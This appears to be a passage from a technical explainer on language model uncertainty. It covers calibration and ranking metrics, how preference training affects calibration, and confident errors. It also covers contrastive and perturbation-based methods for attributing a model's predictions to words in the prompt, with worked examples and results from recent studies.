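### Calibration and ranking

A certainty score is well calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right. It ranks answers well if right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. A score can have either property without the other.

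The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. They then average the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Take 100 answers at two levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
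| 0.6 | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 0 |

The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so the error would also be 0.09 if the first group had a confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.9.

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. The 69 right and 31 wrong answers in the table form 2,139 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 720 of these pairs and ties in 1,059, so the AUROC is only 0.58, even though the calibration error is fairly small.

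A model can score perfectly on one measure and badly on the other. If the model gave all 100 answers a confidence of 0.69, its calibration error would be zero and its AUROC 0.5. If it gave every right answer 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98, its AUROC would be 1 and its calibration error about 0.30.

Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. With some labelled examples, researchers can rescale the scores to match accuracy, as they did when they divided GPT-4o's logits by 4.1. But rescaling can't improve the ranking if it keeps the scores in the same order.

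### What preference training does to calibration

A language model's first and longest stage of training, on ordinary text, favours calibrated probabilities. Suppose that, on a certain kind of question, one answer is right 75% of the time and a second answer is right the remaining 25%, but the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Its average loss, the negative natural logarithm of the right answer's probability, is 0.65. Probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 would lower the loss to 0.56, so training pushes the model towards them.

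Preference training comes later and rewards responses that human raters prefer or a scoring program rates highly. Consider a question with two possible answers, one with a 75% chance of being right and the other 25%, where a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. A model that always gives the likelier answer earns 0.75 on average, while a model that gives the two answers 75% and 25% of the time earns 0.625. The average reward is therefore highest when the model is completely certain of the likelier answer.

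*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) cites findings by Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and OpenAI (2023) that training on human feedback can "collapse" a model's output distribution and harm its calibration. The paper also compared two versions of Llama 2 and found that the chat version's answers depended more on how a question was phrased.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues tested the effect much more widely in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025). They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations on mathematics and trivia questions, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all base models, which have had only the first stage of training, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Small base models did about as well as large ones.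 Many versions with further training were miscalibrated, and typically overconfident.

A comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B suggests that preference training, rather than instruction training in general, worsens calibration. The base model was fairly well calibrated, and so was a version trained to imitate example responses. Calibration was much worse in a third version, which had the same imitation training followed by direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. This comparison covers only one family of models.

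Nakkiran and colleagues also explain when a base model should be calibrated. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment such as "whenever confidence is 70%, lower it to 60%" would reduce its loss. To make such an adjustment, the model has to represent how likely it is to give each final answer before it writes the first word. They tested this explanation by training small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict the models' own distribution of answers. Calibration was better where this prediction was easy to learn. They conjecture that models learn in training what is easy to learn, but they prove only weaker versions of this claim.

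The conversation format could be a confounder. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested instruction-tuned models only in the chat format. Chat models often begin with "Sure" or "Certainly", so the probability of their first token may have little to do with the answer.

### Where more recent models stand

Recent measurements mostly cover open models, since the leading closed ones rarely return token probabilities. Calibration varies widely among them. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, audited small instruction-tuned models. These are their results on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test with ten options per question:

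| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error of token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.16 | 0.50 |

The confidence that these models stated in words had larger errors in every case, from 0.61 to 0.78. On easier tests, neither kind of confidence was consistently better.

The calibration error of token probabilities depends on how confidence is calculated. Suppose a model gives the answer letter "B" a probability of 0.3, the other answer letters 0.1 in total, and words such as "The" the remaining 0.6. Its confidence in B is 0.3 if we use the raw probability, and 0.75 if we divide by the total for all answer letters. Karmakar and Chatterjee compared the two methods across 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, and found that the calibration error differed by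 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, Mistral-7B had an error of 0.89 with raw probabilities and 0.07 with rescaled ones.

The method used to mark answers can also distort the result. When a prompt asked for written reasoning before the answer, average accuracy was 14% using a program that checked only the first character of each response, but 76% using one that searched the same responses for the final answer. The first program's errors would make any model look badly overconfident.

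### The same answers, measured differently

Researchers disagree about whether token probabilities or stated confidence better predicts accuracy. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) show that part of the disagreement may come from what text precedes the answer when researchers measure its probability.

They asked five open instruction-tuned models for a short guess and a probability that it was right, using questions from four datasets. This gave 20 combinations of model and dataset. They then kept each answer, its stated confidence and its mark as right or wrong, and changed only the text before the answer. For each version of that text, they calculated the length-normalised probability of the same answer. The results are averages over the 20 combinations:

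| Confidence score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability with "Answer:" opening the model's reply | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token probability after the original request | 0.308 | 0.757 |
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |

Stated confidence has a higher AUROC than the token probability after a bare question, but a lower one than the token probability after the original request. Both comparisons use the same models, answers and marks. In 8 of the 20 combinations, which score did better changed between the two comparisons, by more than sampling noise could easily explain.

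The same answers can make a model look too cautious or overconfident, depending on whether they follow the bare question or the original request. After the bare question, the average token score was 0.149, which was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations. After the original request, it was 0.732, which was above accuracy in all 20. The calibration errors were nearly equal (0.309 and 0.308) because they measure the size of the gap between score and accuracy, not its direction.

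Most of the change came from the instruction to give a short guess. Also asking for a probability made little further difference. After a bare question, an instruction-tuned model probably tends to open with a full sentence, so a one-word answer gets a low probability even if the sentence would contain the same answer. The low score then reflects the wording more than uncertainty about the fact. The same shift appeared in models with up to 72 billion parameters, but it was weaker in base models.

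There is a good case for using the answer's probability under the prompt that produced it, because its probability under any other prompt doesn't describe something the model did. But the models were consistently overconfident under the original prompt, so their scores would need rescaling before anyone interpreted them as chances of being right.

### Certain of the answer, wrong about the odds

For some requests, no single answer is right, and a good model should spread its probability in a particular way. GPT-4.1's near-certain "Heads" was one of ten scenarios of this kind in the study by Toney-Wails and Wails. They gave each scenario to GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek, five times with a plain prompt and five times with one that specified a fair or random choice. These are some of the results for the second kind of prompt:

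| Scenario | True probability of each outcome | GPT-4.1's average token probability | DeepSeek's average token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0.50 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Six-sided die | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Roulette wheel | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Playing card | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.99 |

Every response was a valid outcome; no die roll was a 7, for example. If we count valid responses as right, a probability of 0.999 for "Heads" is almost perfectly calibrated, but it is far from the 0.5 probability of heads for a fair coin. We therefore have to say what a model's probability is supposed to match before we call the model calibrated.

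Asking for randomness sometimes made the output less random. DeepSeek's average probability for its playing card rose from 0.6 to 0.99 when the prompt asked for a random choice, and it picked the seven of hearts every time. Yet both models could state the correct odds when the researchers discussed the scenarios with them, so the ability to state the odds is evidently separate from the ability to sample according to them. Five samples per prompt are few, but the gaps for the coin and the cards are far too large for this to matter.

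The problem seems at least partly fixable. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) trained 12 models to sample from artificial mathematical distributions. The models also got better at sampling from kinds of distribution they had not been trained on, including some described in ordinary language.

### How common are confident false answers?

A model can also be certain and plainly wrong, even about something it normally gets right. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, measured how often this happens in versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2:

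1. Ask a factual question six times, and keep it only if all six answers are right.
2. Ask it again with a different but reasonable prompt, such as one that tells the model to be accurate, and collect the wrong answers.
3. Measure the certainty of each wrong answer, and count it as confident if it exceeds a threshold.

With the different prompts, models gave wrong answers to about 4 to 14% of the questions they had previously got right every time. For example, Gemma correctly called a solid with five flat faces a pentahedron, then called it a pentagon when the prompt asked for fully correct information.

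Between 9 and 43% of these wrong answers were confident, depending on the model, dataset and measure. The rates for the instruction-tuned versions were as follows:

| Model | First-token probability, TriviaQA | First-token probability, Natural Questions | Semantic entropy, TriviaQA | Semantic entropy, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27% | 30% | 15% | 20% |
| Mistral 7B | 22% | 29% | 23% | 31% |
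| Gemma 2 9B | 25% | 29% | 21% | 24% |

These are shares of the wrong answers, not all answers. If a model gives wrong answers to 5% of the questions it can answer correctly, and a quarter of those wrong answers are confident, the user gets a confident wrong answer to about 1 in 80 such questions. This estimate excludes errors on questions the model could never answer correctly.

Simhi and colleagues called an answer "confident" if its certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, so the word doesn't refer to a fixed level such as 90%. In their results, about a fifth of the base Mistral model's wrong answers had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, and about a fifth of the instruction-tuned version's wrong answers had a probability of at least 0.9.

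Simhi and colleagues found that a model's confident errors under different prompts fell on the same questions much more often than random samples of its wrong answers did. If these errors were random noise, different prompts should produce them on different questions. The overlap suggests that certain questions reliably trigger confident errors in a given model.

Confident errors are a serious problem for any system that withholds uncertain answers. Simhi and colleagues tested methods for doing this and found that they worked well on wrong answers in general but caught far fewer of the confident ones. A simple classifier trained on hidden states did better on these, so the hidden states seem to contain some information about errors that the output probabilities don't.

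### Hard questions or wrong answers?

Many uses of certainty depend on comparing several answers to one question. For example, a program might generate ten solutions to a mathematics problem and keep the one with the highest certainty. A high AUROC over a whole test doesn't show that this will work, because certainty may only separate easy questions from hard ones.

Zhou and colleagues give an example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the easy question are right, and all ten have a certainty of 1. Only one answer to the hard question is right, and all ten have a certainty of 0. Pooling the 20 answers gives 100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher certainty in 81 pairs and ties in 18, so the AUROC is 0.9. But within each question, all the answers have the same certainty, so the AUROC is 0.5 and certainty is useless for choosing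 among them.

They looked for the same pattern in five reasoning models: two sizes of Qwen3, two of Gemma 4, and GPT-OSS-20B. The questions came from two years of AIME, a mathematics competition, and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. For each response, they averaged the certainty of all its tokens. They then measured how often a right answer outscored a wrong answer to the same question, and how often the question with the higher success rate had the higher average certainty:

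| Certainty measure | Right against wrong answers to one question | Easier against harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gap between 1st and 20th token | 0.615 | 0.740 |
| Self-certainty | 0.615 | 0.733 |
| Negative entropy | 0.532 | 0.664 |
| Log-probability of the top token | 0.528 | 0.659 |

Random guessing would score 0.5 in either column. All four measures worked better for identifying easy questions than for identifying right answers, and this held for every model's average. Entropy and the top token's probability, probably the most familiar measures, were close to useless for choosing among answers to the same question. Scores also varied by model, and the logit gap's score for choosing answers was 0.674 for Qwen3-8B but 0.529 for GPT-OSS-20B.

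Pooling also hides this weakness in real data. About 99% of the pairs of right and wrong answers came from different questions, so the logit gap had a pooled AUROC of 0.80, even though its AUROC was 0.58 for pairs from the same question.

Part of the contrast comes from questions that a model always or never gets right. These make it easier for certainty to separate questions, but they can't test how well it chooses between right and wrong answers, because the answers to each question are either all right or all wrong. When Zhou and colleagues left them out, the logit gap's score for separating questions fell from 0.740 to 0.666. This was still higher than its score for choosing answers, but the difference was within the margin of error. For entropy and the top token's probability, the advantage remained. The safer conclusion is that certainty is a weak guide to the right answer among several,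 not that it is always a much better guide to difficulty.

### Which tokens carry the information?

Averaging certainty over a whole response also includes digits and the later pieces of words, which tend to have high certainty whether or not the answer is right. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the average logit gap was 14.6 for ordinary words and 23.1 for digits. At those averages, replacing a tenth of a response's words with digits would raise its average logit gap by about 0.85.

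To correct for token type, the researchers gave words, punctuation, symbols and digits equal weight, regardless of how many there were of each. This slightly improved both kinds of prediction for most models. For Qwen3-8B, the score for separating questions rose from 0.767 to 0.807, and the score for choosing answers from 0.674 to 0.684.

The position in the response mattered more. The first 1,000 tokens were about as useful as longer stretches for telling easy questions from hard ones, but almost no help in predicting which responses would end with the right answer. The information about correctness was mostly near the end. This makes sense because a question's difficulty affects every attempt from the start, while two attempts at the same question may not diverge until later.

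Zhou and colleagues used this pattern to spend computing power more carefully:

1. Draw responses to a question until 32 of them have an average logit gap above a set threshold over their first 1,000 tokens, or until there are 256 responses in total.
2. Rank the responses by their average logit gap over the last 500 tokens.
3. Let each response vote for its answer, with more weight for a higher rank.

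Compared with a simple majority vote over 256 responses, this raised average accuracy from 78.71% to 79.54% and generated 82.4% fewer tokens. The early certainty scores accounted for the reduction in tokens, but alone they would have lowered accuracy slightly, to 78.44%. Weighting the votes by late certainty added 1.10 points. The average gain in accuracy is small. Three models improved over the majority vote, GPT-OSS-20B stayed level, and the larger Gemma lost half a point. A majority vote over 256 responses also uses a lot of compute, and drawing fewer responses for every question would probably achieve part of the reduction in tokens.

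However, a better vote doesn't prove that the score is better. Suppose four of five responses give the same wrong answer with a certainty of 1, and the fifth gives the right answer with a certainty of 2. The scores rank the responses perfectly, but the wrong answer still wins the weighted vote by 4 to 2. Zhou and colleagues therefore tested the scores directly as well as through the votes.

### The answer's probability after written reasoning

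When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the probability of the final answer is conditional on everything it has just written. For a question q, an answer a and a reasoning text r,

P(a given q) = sum of P(r given q) × P(a given q and r) over every possible r

The probability that software reads at the answer token is P(a given q and r) for the one text the model happened to write. It leaves out how likely the model was to write that text, as in the example about the British head of state.

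Suppose a model's reasoning favours option B in 60% of attempts and option C in the other 40%. Each time, the reasoning ends with a clear conclusion, so the model gives the matching letter a probability of 0.99 and the other letter 0.01. Across attempts, the model answers B about 60% of the time, but a user who sees only one attempt will almost always see a probability of 0.99 for the chosen answer. If C is correct, the model is wrong in about 60% of attempts, and nearly all of its wrong answers have an apparent certainty of 99%.

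The 0.99 mainly reflects how well the letter fits the text before it. In "So the answer is B", the "B" is very likely after a valid proof and just as likely after a proof with a mistake in the second line. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this problem with a planned comparison of token probabilities and stated confidence. Once the reasoning had named an option, that option's final probability was strongly biased.

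Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, measured the effect on MMLU, a test with more than 15,000 questions in 57 subjects. Seven models answered each question directly and also after step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen letter in all seven, and the rise was larger for wrong answers than for right ones. The calibration errors of four of the models were:

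| Model | Direct, all questions | After reasoning, all questions | Direct, same answer both times | After reasoning, same answer both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Over all questions, calibration got worse with reasoning in five of the seven models but improved in the two from OpenAI, probably because reasoning also made more of their answers right. The last two columns control for this by including only the questions on which a model chose the same letter with and without reasoning. Accuracy on these questions is therefore identical, but the calibration error rose in all seven models because the written reasoning increased the probability they gave to the same answers.

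In one example, a model had to find the option that is not a symptom of anaphylaxis. Its reasoning described all four options as symptoms, including a slow heartbeat, but the model then chose the slow heartbeat, which was the correct answer. Although the reasoning contradicted this answer, the answer's probability was about 10 percentage points higher than without the reasoning.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that read images and text, argues that reasoning can raise a model's certainty in an answer by converging on it in meaning, even without stating it word for word. Wrong answers tended to have higher final probabilities when the reasoning had mentioned them more often. In a further experiment, a model reasoned and answered repeatedly with all its earlier attempts in its input. From the second round on, the probability of its answer was close to 1, although the only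 thing added was its own earlier text.

Certainty in the final answer does give a little information about whether it is right, but the differences are small and hard to use on a single answer. Averaged over Zhou and colleagues' five models, the logit gap of the answer tokens alone scored 0.633 at separating right from wrong answers to the same question, slightly better than the gap for the whole response. In another example from Fu and colleagues, a coherent but mistaken argument led to a wrong letter with a probability of 94%, while sound arguments usually led to probabilities above 99%.

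The reasoning text itself may contain better clues. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) measured the probability of "Wait" at the start of each new paragraph of a reasoning model's text. For one 32-billion-parameter model, this probability averaged 26% in attempts that ended with a wrong answer and 15% in those that ended with a right one. They also cut the reasoning off at many points and measured the probability of the correct answer at each. In successful attempts, that probability often jumped suddenly instead of rising gradually. These are correlations, so "Wait" may simply be more common on hard problems, and an argument without it can still be invalid.

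Researchers have to sample several complete reasoning texts and count the answers to estimate the model's overall probability of an answer. In the example with options B and C, this would reveal the 60 to 40 split. These shares can also be miscalibrated. When Nakkiran and colleagues let base models reason about school mathematics, the most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was well below 100%, so the models looked underconfident. On harder, competition-style problems, instruction-tuned models were overconfident even by this measure, because separate attempts agreed on wrong answers too often.

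## Which parts of the prompt caused the prediction?

To find out which words in the prompt led to an answer, researchers change part of the prompt, run the model again and compare the two output distributions. Embedding similarity can help them choose a replacement for a word, and the change in output probabilities measures the replacement's effect. Changing the prompt is an intervention, so it can support a causal claim, which neither similarity nor the model's certainty in its answer can support alone. Showing how the effect passed through the layers requires interventions on hidden states.

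### Why "barking" and not "crying"?

Suppose a model reads "Can you stop the dog from" and predicts the next word. We then change one word of the prompt at a time. The probabilities are invented:

| End of the prompt | P("barking") | P("crying") | Log-odds of "barking" against "crying" |
|---|---|---|---|
| the dog from | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.79 |
| the child from | 0.04 | 0.32 | −2.08 |
| the dog with | 0.003 | 0.0005 | 1.79 |

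Replacing "dog" with "child" lowers the log-odds by 3.87. The odds go from 6 to 1 in favour of "barking" to 8 to 1 against it, so this model prefers "barking" because the prompt contains "dog" rather than "child". If "barking" and the word it is compared with are the two most likely predictions, the top probability only moves from 0.30 to 0.32, and a certainty score based on it would barely change.

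Replacing "from" with "with" cuts the probability of "barking" by a factor of 100, while replacing "dog" cuts it only by a factor of 7.5. An explanation of that one probability would therefore rank "from" above "dog". That ranking is correct but not very helpful, because "from" makes any verb ending in "-ing" more likely, "crying" as much as "barking". Comparing the probabilities of two tokens cancels effects that are equal for both, such as the effect of "from" here.

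An explanation of why a model chose one token (the target) rather than another (the foil) is called contrastive. The explanation depends on the foil. In a GPT-2 example from *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022), the word "dog" in the prompt favoured "barking" over "crying", while "stop" favoured it over "walking".

### Erasing a word or estimating the effect

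Yin and Neubig adapted three existing methods to this kind of question. Let D be the target's logit minus the foil's, which equals the log-odds of the target against the foil.

- Erasure: set a prompt token's input embedding to zero, run the model again and record how much D falls.
- Gradient × input: calculate how fast D responds to a tiny change in each entry of the token's embedding, then take the dot product of these rates with the embedding.
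- Gradient norm: add up the absolute sizes of the rates. This gives the strength of a token's influence but not its direction.

Erasure measures a real change in D, but it needs one run of the model per token. Gradients take much less compute, but gradient × input assumes that D changes at a constant rate as the embedding shrinks to zero. Suppose D rises steadily from 0 to 3 as we scale the embedding of "dog" from zero to half its length, then stays at 3. Erasing "dog" lowers D by 3, but gradient × input gives "dog" a score of 0, because a tiny change at full length doesn't affect D. Integrated gradients, another common method, averages the rates along a straight line from a neutral baseline to the real embedding. With a baseline of zero, the rate is 6 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average gives the correct score of 3.

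Yin and Neubig tested the contrastive versions on sentences in which grammar determines the relevant word. In "Katherine can't help herself", for example, "Katherine" rules out "himself". They scored each method by the average of 1/rank for the relevant word, so always ranking it first would score 1. With GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, contrast raised the score of erasure from 0.64 to 0.71, compared with 0.59 for random rankings. With GPT-2, the score rose from 0.61 to 0.65, compared with 0.58 for random rankings. When GPT-2 preferred the ungrammatical word, contrastive methods had no clear advantage. The test measures agreement with grammar, so it is better evidence that the explanations are plausible than that they are faithful.

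In a user study, ten graduate students in machine learning made 4,000 guesses about which of two words GPT-2 preferred. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 63.1% with ordinary erasure and 64.6% with contrastive erasure. For gradient × input, contrast raised accuracy from 64.0% to 65.6%. These gains in accuracy were small, but contrast raised the share of erasure explanations that participants called useful from 46.5% to 64.9%.

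Yin and Neubig also grouped foils by which prompt words made the model less likely to predict them. When the target was "he", the group containing "she" also contained "her", "herself" and "hers", but the tokens with the most similar embeddings to "she" included "he", "they" and "it". Tokens with similar embeddings therefore do not always belong to the same group.

### Later tests of contrastive methods

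In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) tested whether such rankings are faithful to the model. They masked the 10% of words that a method ranked highest and asked a second model, the editor, to fill the gaps so that Gemma-2b would classify the text differently. If Gemma's answer didn't change, they masked another 10%, up to half of the text. If a ranking is faithful, changing the answer should take less masking.

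On film reviews, with a Gemma trained for that task and one of the editors, gradient norm needed 33.5% of the words on average, erasure 35.5%, random rankings 44.6% and integrated gradients 45.7%. Integrated gradients was averaged over only five points on the line, which may have been too few. With a general instruction-tuned Gemma, the best method needed 40.8% and random rankings 44.8%. On news topics, no method consistently beat random rankings for that model.

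Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied the idea to mistakes on standard benchmarks. They looked for the first wrong token and a foil that would have put the model back on a correct path, and required the wrong token's logit to exceed the foil's by more than 1. Only 17 to 41% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, had such a pair. They then divided the logit difference among the prompt tokens by working backwards through the layers.

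In one case, the prompt forbade commas and Qwen3-0.6B wrote one anyway. The word "commas" had hardly counted against writing one, whereas in Qwen3-4B it clearly did. Tan and colleagues saw a recognisable pattern in the prompt tokens in most of the usable failures in instruction following, coding and agent tasks, most often too little weight on a relevant word. Masking about two of the top-ranked tokens was enough, on average, to stop the model from making its error. Many mathematics failures remained unexplained. For example, Qwen3-0.6B wrote the wrong digit while calculating 1.0175 to the power of 20, and no word in the prompt obviously explains the mistake.

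### Testing a model that returns only text

All of these methods need logits or gradients, which the leading closed models mostly don't return. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, propose Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis, or DBSA, which needs only the model's responses:

1. Sample several responses to the original prompt (40 by default in their code).
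2. Pick a word in the prompt and find a few close neighbours for it.
3. Substitute one neighbour and sample responses to the changed prompt.
4. Use a separate embedding model to turn each whole response into a vector.
5. Calculate the energy distance between the two sets of responses.
6. Shuffle the responses between the two sets many times. The share of shuffles with at least as large a distance is the p-value.
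7. Average the distances and p-values over the neighbours and over every place where the word occurs.

The energy distance is

2 × (average distance between the sets) − (average distance within the original set) − (average distance within the changed set)

If responses from different sets are 0.30 apart on average, and those within each set are 0.20 and 0.22 apart, the energy distance is 2 × 0.30 − (0.20 + 0.22) = 0.18. If the replacement has no effect, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. We subtract the distances within each set because two responses to the same prompt also differ by chance.

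Rauba and colleagues describe a method that takes replacements from nearest neighbours in embedding space, but in their experiments they used synonyms from GPT-4, which they found worked better than neighbours from word embeddings. The published results therefore don't test whether token embeddings are a good source of replacements.

Using a synonym as the replacement also changes what the test measures. Suppose replacing "dog" with "puppy" in the invented prompt gives "barking" a probability of 0.28 and "crying" 0.06. The log-odds fall by only 0.25, compared with 3.87 when the replacement is "child". The small drop mostly shows that the model reacts similarly to two words for a dog. A low DBSA score can therefore mean that the exact wording doesn't matter, even if the word's meaning is essential.

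Rauba and colleagues tried DBSA on four short prompts, about a contract, a patient, insider trading and a faulty product. Changing how they measured distance between response vectors made little difference, and the results became more stable with more samples. The models ranked the words very differently, with rank correlations from −0.07 to 0.44. The researchers interpret this as DBSA detecting real differences between models, but noisy scores would also produce low correlations. Running the analysis twice on one model and correlating the two rankings would help distinguish between these explanations. The study had no ground truth for which words mattered and did not compare DBSA with another method.

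DBSA averages the p-values of a word's neighbours, which can hide a strong effect. If one neighbour has a p-value of 0.001 and two others have 0.5, the average is 0.33. Rauba and colleagues take the lack of significant effects in the medical example as a sign of stability, but averaging may have hidden an effect. DBSA also requires many responses. With 40 responses per version and three neighbours per word, a prompt of 70 different words takes 8,440 responses.

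### Swapping in the nearest token

In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) replaced single tokens in film reviews with their nearest neighbours by cosine similarity and measured how far the internal vectors of a BERT sentiment classifier moved. Across 500 reviews, the swaps that moved the input embeddings least mostly involved punctuation and numbers. Swapping rare words moved them more than swapping common words. The shifts generally grew from layer to layer, except at the last.

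Only one token changes, so the shift at the input is essentially the distance between two entries in the embedding table. A small shift for a comma means that another token has a similar embedding, but it doesn't establish that commas are unimportant in a particular review. Conti and colleagues measured internal shifts but not changes in the output probabilities, so their results can't show which words caused the model to classify a review as positive. A swap could move the hidden states a long way without affecting the classification, or move them slightly in a direction that reverses it.

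### Finding the steps that small changes disturb

Another approach keeps the words the same but changes their embeddings slightly. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to find weak steps in written reasoning. One version adds small random numbers to all the embeddings of the question and the response, repeats this 20 times, and measures how much the log-probability of each response token varies. The other calculates which direction would make the whole response less likely, moves every embedding slightly that way, and measures how far each response token's log-probability falls.

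In a puzzle about footballers who swap positions, Llama 3.1 8B wrote "left midfielder" where "right midfielder" was correct. Random noise lowered the probability of "left" from 0.773 to 0.696 and raised that of "right" from 0.222 to 0.295, so the log-odds of "left" over "right" fell from 1.25 to 0.86. Later in the response, the word "At" had a probability of only 0.252, because "After" and "Now" were also good ways to start the sentence. Noise lowered it only to 0.248. Someone judging by probability alone would doubt "At" more than the incorrect "left".

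Wen and colleagues collected responses that contained a mistake, flagged the 10% of sentences with the highest scores, and checked whether these included the first wrong sentence. GPT-5.6 marked the mistakes, and its choice agreed with human checks in 93.9% of 180 cases. Some of the results:

| Score used to flag sentences | Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B, logic | gpt-oss-20b, science | Qwen3.5-27B, science |
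|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the harmful direction | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Random noise | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Highest token entropy | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

Noise in the harmful direction found about twice as many errors as entropy did in Llama's responses, but it missed more than half. The science results are less certain because they come from 100 responses per model instead of 300. The method was also poor at separating false claims from true ones in biographies. It scored 0.58 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance, while a method that compares several sampled responses scored 0.78 to 0.89. Evidently, a model can make a false claim about a person that small changes to the text don't affect.

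The noise affects every earlier token at once, so a high score shows where the response is fragile but not which part of the prompt is responsible. Identifying that part would require perturbing one part at a time.

### Objections and controls

Replacing words can produce text that no one would write, or text that means the opposite. Words used in similar contexts have close embeddings even if their meanings differ. In the BERT classifier, the nearest neighbours of "ashamed" were "embarrassed" and then "proud". Deleting words or inserting placeholders often produces unusual text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured the share of altered film reviews to which the instruction-tuned Gemma assigned a lower likelihood than to 99% of the originals. The share was 93 to nearly 100% with placeholders, 20 to 81% with deletion, and 1 to 11% when an editor model rewrote the masked words fluently. The best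 attribution methods were also largely the same across the three editor models, but not across the cruder replacements. Fluent replacements may still not have the intended meaning, so someone has to check them and report opposites separately from synonyms.

It is hard to change only one property of a word. "Child" differs from "dog" in species, in the sounds it suggests and in how often it appears in text. The synonym replacements in the insider-trading prompt changed "his" to "her", and "insider" to "in-house", which makes the alleged crime hard to recognise. Several replacements that share one property can narrow down the cause. If "barking" stays ahead with "seal" and "fox" but not with "cat" and "child", the relevant property is probably that the animal barks. Changing a word that shouldn't matter, such as "Can" to "Could", provides a baseline, because almost any edit shifts the probabilities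 a little.

Tests that replace one word at a time fail when words can stand in for each other. Suppose a prompt mentions a dog twice, and the log-odds of "barking" against "crying" are 1.8 if either mention remains but −0.5 if neither does. Replacing one mention has no effect, so each looks irrelevant, but replacing both lowers the log-odds by 2.3. Shapley values account for this by averaging a word's effect over every order in which the words could be replaced. Each mention has no effect when it is replaced first and an effect of 2.3 when it is replaced second, so its Shapley value is 1.15. DBSA replaces only one occurrence at a time, so it may underrate repeated words.

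The number of combinations doubles with every word, so computing exact Shapley values is impractical for long prompts. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei et al., 2025) reduces the computation by testing whole sentences first and then splitting only the most important ones into phrases and words. Two of its three methods remove several units together. The methods can also use the similarity between responses when log-probabilities aren't available, and some of these similarity measures gave nearly the same explanations. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses a sample of deletions to learn how much weight to give each attention component, so later explanations need much less computation.

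Methods that change embeddings directly face a different objection, because a model in training receives only vectors from its embedding table. A vector of zeros is usually not in that table, and neither are most points on the line that integrated gradients follow. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), this line runs from padding tokens to the real ones, and halfway along it no position holds the embedding of any word. Wen and colleagues partly answer the objection by letting the model continue from the noisy embeddings, and their examples remain coherent and on topic. Their random noise is also small, with a typical length of about 0.064 in a model with 4,096 entries per embedding. Researchers can compare this length with the distance to the nearest real token. The most direct control is to replace the highlighted words with other real words. If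 this gives a different result from changing the embeddings, the replacement is better evidence because it uses a prompt that the model could receive.

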